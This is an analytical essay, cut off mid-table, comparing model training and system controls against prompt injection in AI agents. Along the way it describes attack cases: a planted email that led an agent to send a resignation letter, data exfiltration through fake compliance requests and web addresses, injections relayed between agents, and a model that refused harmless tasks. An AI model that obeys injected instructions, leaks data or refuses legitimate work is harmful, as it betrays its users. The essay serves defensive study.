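AI agents now do some of the work of help desks and payment clerks, and people can deceive them too. An agent has to read emails, web pages and files to do its job. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in one of these to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the company's browser agent in which an email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as genuine and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports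 that after a security update, the agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do.

The user in this example did nothing careless. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in 2025, didn't depend on a careless user either. Cross (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that hidden text in an email could make the assistant send out confidential data without anyone clicking on anything. User training can't prevent that, but a developer can train the model to ignore injected instructions, which is a model-level defence. A system-level defence limits what the agent can read, send or do, whatever the model outputs.

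### An agent surrounded by liars

Early prompt injections could be as simple as a command for AI agents added to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now look more like social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people.

Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025. It was an email that appeared to follow up on a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary chores, such as finalising job descriptions, it included a request to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system", and it claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to do this. When a tester asked ChatGPT to research their emails about hiring, the attack worked half the time.

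A filter that scans incoming text for malicious commands will usually miss an email like this. OpenAI compares catching one to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. Employees whose real IT department asks for passwords by phone have much the same problem.

OpenAI likens an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie about a missing payment or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some of the lies to succeed, so its software caps the refunds. OpenAI wants similar limits on agents, and ChatGPT already has one, a check for private information in outgoing web requests.

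A vending machine in OpenAI's office shows why such limits are useful. An agent called Vendy ran the machine, and OpenAI attacked it with GPT-Red, a model built to find injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to cut prices, cancel another customer's order and offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. Better training might have made such attacks less likely to succeed. But if the payment software had rejected discounts of more than 20%, Vendy could have lost at most $20 on a $100 item, even when an attack succeeded.

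This is the economic case against user training, applied to a machine. Training a model works quite differently from training staff, so it isn't necessarily as poor an investment.

### How developers train models to resist

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. Nothing in the stream forces the model to treat one part as instructions and another as information, so developers have to teach it the difference.

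The simplest way to train a model against manipulation is to show it examples. *ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its training examples from encyclopedia passages. In one, the user asks how often a student magazine is published, and someone has inserted an unrelated question into the passage. The right response is to answer "twice" and ignore the inserted question. StruQ, an older method, also puts the user's request and the outside material in separate parts of the input, then trains the model to respond only to the request.

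SecAlign, a later method, uses preference training. For each injected passage, the developer supplies a good answer, which does what the user asked, and a bad answer, which obeys the injection. Training then minimises

−ln σ(β × [ln(P(good)/P₀(good)) − ln(P(bad)/P₀(bad))]).

Here P is the probability the model now gives to an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant the developer chooses, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the bad answer less likely. The model therefore learns what to avoid as well as what to do. Meta SecAlign adds a separate, labelled place in the input for untrusted text.

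Such training can make a model ignore instructions that the user wants it to follow. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with the tasks in an email from Alice. In the email, Alice asks for a personalised letter based on a résumé, but a model trained with Meta SecAlign replies that it can't see any tasks. On a benchmark where the outside material mostly contains useful instructions, this model completed 56.4% of tasks, compared with 78.2% for a model with no defence, and 74.4% of attacks on it still succeeded. ReasAlign, which trains the model to reason about the user's intention before it answers, completed 94.6% of tasks and let through 3.6% of attacks. Li and colleagues designed ReasAlign, so an independent comparison would be useful, but the résumé example shows a real problem for any method that teaches a model to ignore all instructions in outside material.

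A priority order among instructions is more flexible. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank whatever the agent finds in a document. An agent can then carry out the tasks in Alice's email because the user asked it to, but it shouldn't follow an instruction in the email to override the user.

All of these methods need attacks to train on, and people can write only so many. OpenAI has automated the work in a loop:

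1. An attacking model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks, makes the attacking model better at finding them.
5. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that worked, and the search starts again.

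This produced attacks that human testers had not found, some of which led the agent through dozens of harmful steps. OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, came closest to the embedded training that employers use. They inserted injections into records of agents doing routine tasks and let a small model respond. When a response was unsafe, a stronger model explained what was wrong with it and why the correct action was better. They then trained the small model on these explanations, much as an employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email gets a lesson about that email.

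Training worked far better on the models than on employees. On a standard set of attacks, the success rate fell from 7.6% to 1.3% for one model and from 17.0% to 1.1% for another. Those are reductions of 83% and 94%, compared with about 12% in the San Diego trial. One difference is that San Diego's staff left most of their lessons unfinished, while a model can't skip its training.

### How often attacks still succeed

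OpenAI tests its models against two kinds of injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, malicious instructions arrive through a tool, for example in a web page or an email. The table combines TechRepublic's report with figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and from Cross, who takes the indirect figure for GPT-6 Sol from a research blog.

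| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, an indirect attack was about 75 times as likely to succeed as a direct one. This is probably because the rule for direct attacks is simple: the developer always outranks the user. With indirect attacks, the agent can't just ignore everything in an email, because the email often contains what it needs for the task. For an agent that reads other people's messages, indirect attacks matter most.

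GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cut the success rate of indirect attacks by 94%. But GPT-6 Sol let through nearly 14 times as many as Astra, so a company can't assume that models of the same generation are equally safe.

These figures are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's own tests, and they don't measure the chance of a break-in at a real company. Other figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a large public one, with a team that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Gray Swan's benchmark measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Claude figures are from The Decoder.

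| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic published their results separately and may have used different settings, so small differences between them may not mean much. The improvement within each company is more informative. Astra's 8.5% still implies an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, about three times the rate in OpenAI's own indirect test. So a developer's own test may make a model look safer than someone else's would.

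Newer models aren't always more robust. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on a test of known injections, down from 99.8% for the model before it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI had seen setbacks in the jailbreak resistance of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. Jailbreaks are attempts by users themselves to get harmful help, not prompt injections, but the setbacks are another sign that security can get worse from one version to the next.

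### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows how a model handles known tricks. Real attackers look for new ones when those stop working, as phishers did when banks told customers to read web addresses.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of a set of published defences, many of which had looked strong in their developers' own tests. Most of the defences failed.

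Wang and colleagues later found the same weakness in Meta SecAlign. A model that learned to attack it succeeded more than 60% of the time. Their own defense kept the rate below 20%, still far above its rate of about 1% against standard attacks. The last two figures come from different benchmarks, so the attacker's learning may not explain the whole gap.

Since then, developers have begun to train and test their models with attackers that adapt. Fake Chain-of-Thought, a technique GPT-Red used, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tests its models against an attacker that keeps rewriting its injections. In coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker's success rate fell from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026).

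Progress has been greater in web browsing. Without additional safeguards, attacks on browser agents succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports a rate of zero across 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, although the model could still be vulnerable in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. Safeguards outside the model can also produce very low rates. They reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%.

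Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to manipulation varied greatly with the task. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to manipulate it in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running the same model to try to make it reveal a secret. The agent had explicit rules against revealing secrets in response to anything in an email, and none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The challenge tested only one narrow goal, and the participants may have been less skilled or less persistent than an automated attacker. Willison takes the result as a sign that the developers' training is working, but still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

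A buyer therefore learns little from a single success rate for a model. The rate for an agent with similar tools and tasks, against an attacker that can adapt, would be more useful.

### Where training a model is the better investment

Unlike the security advice that Herley criticised, training a model takes none of the user's time, and the developer can spread the expense over every copy. If a developer spends $10 million a year hardening a model that 10 million people use, the cost is $1 per person, or less than two minutes of work at $35 an hour. The simulated phishing programme considered earlier cost about $25 per employee. The $10 million is an assumption, but even at ten times that figure, training the model would cost less per person than the phishing programme.

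The developer has to pay for more training as new attacks and new models appear. But it doesn't have to pay for each new user, whereas an employer has to train each new employee. A fix also reaches users quickly. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections, the company trained a new version of the agent and gave it to all Atlas users.

Checking whether training worked is also much easier with a model than with employees. The San Diego researchers had to compare different groups of people and account for who finished the quizzes. A developer can use the old version of a model as the control group, running the same attacks on both versions as many times as it likes and counting how many legitimate tasks each completes.

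These measurements can still mislead. A developer that chooses its own attacks is tempted to choose easy ones, just as a manager is tempted to send staff easy phishing emails. Tests also go out of date, and OpenAI has retired two of its injection tests because recent models did too well on them. Some models may behave differently when they detect a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, though that doesn't establish that recognising them affects its injection scores.

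### The same weakness in every copy

Employees differ in their habits and suspicions, so an email that fools one may not fool the next. If 1,000 employees each have an independent 1% chance of falling for a message, about ten will. Copies of a model are much more alike, so a message that fools one is more likely to fool the others.

Now suppose the recipients are 1,000 identical agents, and 1% of messages work on all of them while the rest work on none. The average is again ten successes per message, but any message that works compromises every agent. A company with one agent may not care about the difference, but it matters a great deal to the developer and to anyone who insures many companies that use the same model.

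Real agents fall between these extremes. They have different instructions and read different material, and a model's responses vary from one run to the next, which is why the restructuring email worked only half the time. But agents can also pass an injection to each other. Cross reports that in simulations, OpenAI's testers found injections that made an agent copy them into its emails, files and chat messages, where other agents could read them. Attackers similarly used stolen accounts at one German university to phish the next, but they had to write the emails themselves.

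Copies also make repeated attempts more dangerous. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, just as with 100 employees. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance is 10%. It would be 19% at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, compared with 98% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%.

Assuming that attempts are independent is too pessimistic here, as it was for phishing emails in San Diego. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 15 attempts would be enough for a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. But the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. Some situations seem to be much easier to exploit than others, so an attacker may succeed almost immediately in one and fail hundreds of times in another.

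However, an attacker doesn't have to make all the attempts on the victim. Anyone who can use the same model can set up a similar agent in private, try thousands of injections on it and send the victim only one that works. A fraudster can't practise on a copy of the payment clerk. Because the failed attempts happen in private, the victim also can't notice a flood of them, like the 6,000 emails that got the agent's Google account suspended in the public challenge.

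Rehearsal may be cheap, too. The challenge cost about $500 in model usage, or 8 cents per attempt. At a success rate of 0.21%, an attacker would need 476 attempts on average to find a working injection, which would cost about $40. An ordinary criminal would probably need more attempts than GPT-Red, and an injection that works in rehearsal may fail against the real agent. But the attacker can reuse the injection on every company with a similar agent, so even a search that costs thousands of dollars could be profitable.

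Better training still helps because it forces attackers to make more attempts. At a success rate of 0.001%, an attacker would need 100,000 attempts on average, which would cost about $8,300. That might discourage a gift card thief, but not someone who wants to empty a cryptocurrency exchange.

### Does the comparison with human scams mislead?

OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." The Decoder objects to the comparison because scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and inattention, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. Language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. On this view, the comparison makes the flaw seem normal and shifts responsibility towards users.

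Some attacks have no human equivalent. Fake Chain-of-Thought imitates the model's own reasoning, whereas a fraudster can't make an employee mistake his words for her own thoughts. Developers may be able to eliminate such attacks with better training or a different design. The restructuring email, however, relied on a plausible story and a false claim of authority, and might have fooled a new employee too. A model that could perfectly distinguish emails from its user's instructions would still have to judge whether an email's claims were true.

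The objection also overestimates how much training helps people, since the phishing trials found that it achieves little. And it relies partly on an old result, that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Models have improved considerably since then, with no comparable improvement among employees. OpenAI even expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does, although it adds that using such a model won't always be feasible or cost-effective.

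The Decoder is right about responsibility, though, and Anderson's rule applies here too. Only the developer can retrain the model, but the user loses the money or the job. OpenAI also advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when possible, review confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad requests such as telling the agent to deal with all their email. Each precaution takes the user's time or makes the agent less useful, so this advice has to pass the same test as the advice to read web addresses.

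## What do controls around a model prevent, and what do they cost?

Even a well-trained model will probably follow some injected instructions, so it matters what an agent can do when it does. OpenAI analyses this with two terms from software security. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email that it reads. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so an agent that reads hostile email but can only write summaries can do little more than mislead its user. Similarly, outsiders have no way to influence an agent that can send money but reads only its user's instructions.

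For an injection that reaches the agent, the chance of harm is

f × s,

where f is the chance that it fools the model and s is the chance that the action the model then attempts goes through. Training lowers f, while controls outside the model lower s. If f is 2% and s is 5%, one injection in 1,000 does harm. But an attacker who knows the controls will choose an action that they allow, so s can be much higher in a real attack than in a test.

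*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) uses the simple example of an agent that has to summarise the most recent email from Alice and draft a reply. Suppose an attacker has added a line to that email telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. A developer could limit the damage by restricting the agent's tools, fixing its plan in advance or checking what it sends out.

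### Restricting the tools

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Before the agent reads any email, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions. For this task, the list might let the agent search for email from Alice and save a draft addressed to her. Ordinary software checks each action against the list and blocks any that isn't on it. If the injected line fools the agent into trying to forward the inbox, the checkpoint blocks the attempt and returns an instruction to continue with the original task.

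A fixed list would be too rigid for a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", because nobody knows beforehand which tools that will take. Progent therefore lets the model propose a new list as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about rules, then checks whether

A(new list) ⊆ A(old list),

where A is the set of actions that a list permits. If the new list permits nothing extra, it takes effect at once. Otherwise somebody has to approve it. The guarantee is that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval.

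This guarantee holds only if the user's request is honest and the first list is narrow enough. It also covers only actions the list forbids. An injection could still put a false claim in the summary or a malicious link in the draft to Alice, since both use permitted tools. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices.

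Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks involving email, banking, travel and Slack. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

In these tests, the system approved every new list automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee therefore gave no protection, and the low rates mean that injections seldom caused the model writing the lists to add a dangerous permission. Xiang and colleagues criticise this part of the design because that model reads raw text from outside, so an attacker could target it with an injection. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have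 had few of them to check.

Progent also helped models that already resisted injections well. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without it and 0.5% with it.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, gives the attacker even less influence over what the agent does. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split the agent into two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Applied to Alice's email, the steps are:

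1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email from Alice, has it summarised, has a reply written and saves the reply as a draft.
2. Separate software runs the program. It fetches the email but never shows it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a summary and a reply.
4. The software records that both texts came from Alice's email. Before any tool uses them, it checks whether the developer's policies allow data from that source to go there.

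The injected line may fool the second model, but the program contains no step for forwarding the inbox, and nothing in the email can add one. This property is called control-flow integrity. It doesn't protect the contents of the summary or the draft, which is why CaMeL also needs the policies in step 4. For example, a policy might let the agent create a calendar event only if every invitee is trusted.

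CaMeL relies on the user's request being trustworthy and the policies being correct. It also needs exact documentation for every tool, because the planning model has to write code for results it never receives. The software must also track where data came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it can lose track when untrusted data affects a value only indirectly, by determining which part of the program runs.

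They measured the drawbacks in October 2026 on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. Each agent ran CaMeL without data policies, and they tested each model against 949 attacks.

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
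| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |

(The completion rates for Fable 5 leave out 52 of the 97 tasks, because the model often refused harmless requests in this benchmark.)

With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 became far safer but completed only half as many tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 13 fewer tasks in every 100, and its security didn't measurably improve because none of the benchmark's attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. The benefit for the best models is now too small for this benchmark to measure, but CaMeL could still help them, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and a determined attacker would look for better ones.

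The loss in performance also depends on the work. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 67.0% with CaMeL, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%. A company would have to measure the loss on its own tasks.

### How an injection gets past several secure agents

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL exploited the handover from one agent to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained an injection. The injection did not affect the agent that read the database or the coordinating agent, because their planning models never saw it. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into an instruction to a third agent, in effect "send this summary to Julie". The third agent treated the whole message as coming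 from its user, so it followed the injection and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Something similar happens in offices when a colleague forwards a message containing a stranger's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix the problem between agents by splitting each message into instructions and data. Their software rejects any instruction that contains outside data. After this change, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell from 73.2% to 66.0%.

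*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the idea with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that developers can verify properties of an agent before it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents Fides, a planner that labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. Unlike CaMeL, Fides chooses one action at a time. It hides the results of earlier actions from its planning model where necessary.

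Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches in advance for everything that might appear. The average plan needed 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The best models kept at most 57% of their usual performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

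Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack their own design. Many plans include a branch for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one. The agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site while still following its plan.

### Checking what goes out

An attacker can use an injection to steal data even if the agent can't send email. The injection can include an instruction to open a web address with the contents of the inbox added at the end, and the attacker's server receives them as soon as the agent requests the page.

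OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether an agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. If so, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. It covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

OpenAI presents keeping sensitive information from leaving silently as a goal, not a proven guarantee. Safe Url has to recognise the information, which is harder if the injection makes the agent reword or encode it first. It also wouldn't stop harm that involves nothing confidential, such as the resignation letter in OpenAI's own test.

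OpenAI's March 2026 post gives neither an attack success rate for Safe Url nor a count of lost tasks, so we can't compare Safe Url with Progent or CaMeL. OpenAI does say that in most known cases the trained model refuses before the check is needed. The check probably interferes little with a task like Alice's email, since summarising and drafting send nothing to a third party.

### Where fixed plans break

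Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argue that rigid controls look better in tests than they would in use. Suppose an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing system and plot them, but the company has moved the service and the address in the agent's plan now returns an error. An agent held to a fixed plan would keep failing, because it couldn't read the new documentation and adapt as a useful agent would.

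A plan can include branches for some errors, but not for everything. When a programmer asks an agent to fix failing tests, the next step depends on an error log that doesn't exist until the tests have run. The agent may also need permission to open files that nobody could have listed at the start.

Fixed policies have the same problem. One of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo lets the agent send money only if the recipient's details come from the user. This blocks a reasonable request to pay the bill in a supplier's email. It may also allow fraud when the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers. Naming Joe satisfies the policy, but the agent looks up the price online, where an attacker can inflate it.

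AgentDojo hardly tests any of this. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or its permissions along the way. A system that failed all of these would lose just 6% of its score, but it would fail 40% of the tasks in a job where 40% were like that. These figures may understate the problem, because a model may not foresee everything it needs even when a task can be planned in advance. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points with CaMeL on the version of the benchmark with several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most such failures to committing to a plan too early.

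However, if an agent can change its plan in response to what it reads, an attacker who controls some of that text can change the plan too, so someone or something has to distinguish harmless changes from malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues think that simple rules can't always do this, because a rule can't determine whether a new web address is relevant to the user's request. They would let a language model decide, but show it only a structured description of the proposed change, never the raw email or web page. A person would still have to settle some questions, such as which emails count as "urgent".

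They concede that this gives up any complete guarantee and aim instead to make attacks expensive. Their position paper supports these proposals with examples, not measurements. But the criticism of AgentDojo is convincing, and it applies to both Progent's and CaMeL's results.

### A test in which the controls failed

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested agents on 40 longer tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. The agents typed commands into a shell, a text interface that can do almost anything on a computer. The injections were in places such as file contents, file names and terminal output. The researchers compared two system-level controls with no control, using 200 combinations of task and attack for each.

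| Model | Attacks: no control | Attacks: CaMeL-style | Attacks: Progent | Tasks: no control | Tasks: CaMeL-style | Tasks: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
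| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Neither control measurably reduced attacks on any model, and Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by about two-thirds or more for three of the four models with recorded figures. Meta SecAlign, the model-level defence described earlier, cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one.

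This is far from the results Progent and CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo. One reason is that Nguyen and colleagues tested adapted versions. They warn against applying their results to every form of either design. Progent relies on named tools with clearly defined inputs, so a rule about sending email has an obvious meaning. In a shell, however, sending an email, deleting a folder and doing a harmless calculation can all begin with the same command to run a Python script. The CaMeL-style control left out more of the original design. It kept the idea of a policy based only on the user's request, but omitted the separate model for reading untrusted text and the software that runs the plan.

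The scoring may also have understated how well the controls worked. A language model judged each run from its record and was told to count an agent as compromised if it followed the injection even partially. An agent that tried to upload a private key could therefore count as compromised even if the control had blocked the upload. That would hide the main benefit of a system-level control, which is to prevent harm after the model has been fooled. Nguyen and colleagues also had an automatic check for actual damage, but they report only the judge's verdicts for these defences.

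The jump for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is doubtful for another reason. In the main experiment, a spending limit cut many of its runs short, which made the model look safer than it was. If the same happened in the runs without Progent here, the comparison means little.

None of this makes up for the lost tasks. A company that put such a gate in front of a shell could end up with a much less useful agent and no evidence of better security.

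A much simpler measure worked better than either control. Nguyen and colleagues told the agent to obey only the user's original request, and repeated the instruction after everything it read. On especially vulnerable tasks, the attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The reminder takes almost no effort to add, although Gemma-3-12B completed noticeably fewer tasks with it. It also works only if the model obeys it, so an attacker who adapts may find a way around it.

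INFUSE contains some evidence that the software around a model matters too. The researchers repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models running in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% worked again. Part of the drop may be luck, because attacks chosen for having worked once will not all work twice, but it is probably too large to be luck alone.

### Leaving it to the user

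Progent and Safe Url can both prompt the user in uncertain cases, and many coding agents used to prompt before nearly every command. These prompts return the security decision to the user, whose attention Herley wanted to save.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them.

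Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Even so, we would expect this decline if seeing dozens of harmless requests teaches people that they can stop reading them.

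Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

A developer who gets 100 requests a day, spends ten seconds on each and works 230 days a year will spend 64 hours a year on them, worth about $3,800 at $60 an hour. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer will see 2.3 dangerous ones a year and stop about 0.3 at the 13.6% rate. Stopping one dangerous request therefore takes about 200 hours of attention, worth $12,000. Clicking faster would take less time, but the developer would presumably stop fewer dangerous requests.

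A sandbox can reduce the number of requests by letting the agent run commands in an environment isolated from the rest of the computer and the network. If a sandbox made 80% of the requests unnecessary, the developer would spend 13 hours a year on the remaining 20 a day. With so few requests, the catch rate might stay near 17%. The cost of stopping a dangerous command would then fall to about $2,000, assuming that every dangerous command still led to a request.

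The 80% is only an assumption, and the saving has drawbacks. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Coding agents often need both kinds of access.

Asking users about bigger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they show that people read the plans.

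### Letting a model approve

Anthropic responded by replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the check as an option in March, and it became the default for most subscribers in August. A second model examines each risky action before it runs. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the web pages and files that the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. An injected instruction therefore can't reach the checker directly, and the agent can't sway its decision with explanations. This design is close to what Xiang and colleagues recommend.

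The check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so asking people as well would have raised the total to only 89.6% while taking a lot of their attention.

The check does worse on subtler cases, missing 17% of 52 real incidents in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for example by taking a vague request to clean something up as permission to overwrite shared work. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

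In a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. For the developer with 23,000 requests a year, that would be about 92 mistakes. Most should cause little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way without involving the user.

Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, with 720 attempts on each model. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with the check switched on. Without it, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The models' training already prevented almost all the attacks, so the check could add little. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a similar check in Codex reduced successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%. OpenAI updated that check shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the newer version may do better.

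## When should the model be hardened, and when the system around it?

The value of a control depends on how well the model resists attacks without it and on how much legitimate work the control prevents. An expected-loss calculation expresses both in dollars.

### Comparing the two in dollars

The expected loss from attacks on an agent is

L = N × f × H,

where N is the number of attacks the agent meets, f is the attack success rate and H is the average harm from a successful attack. Hardening the model, which means training it to resist manipulation, lowers f. Controls around the model mostly lower H, because they limit what a deceived model can do, but they also stop or delay some legitimate tasks. If a control prevents a share r of the loss and wrongly blocks B tasks worth v each, its net benefit is

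r × L − B × v,

minus whatever it costs to build and maintain.

Suppose a company's agent does a million tasks a year and faces 1,000 attacks, of which 1% succeed and do $5,000 of harm each. (These numbers are invented.) Ten attacks succeed, so L, the yearly harm, is $50,000. A better-trained model that halves the success rate saves $25,000. A rule that prevents 90% of the harm saves $45,000. If the rule also blocks 5,000 legitimate tasks worth $2 each, the company loses $10,000 of work, and the net saving is $35,000.

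The rule wins here, but modest changes to the numbers reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Expected loss | Saving from the better model | Net saving from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| The rule blocks 15,000 tasks | $50,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
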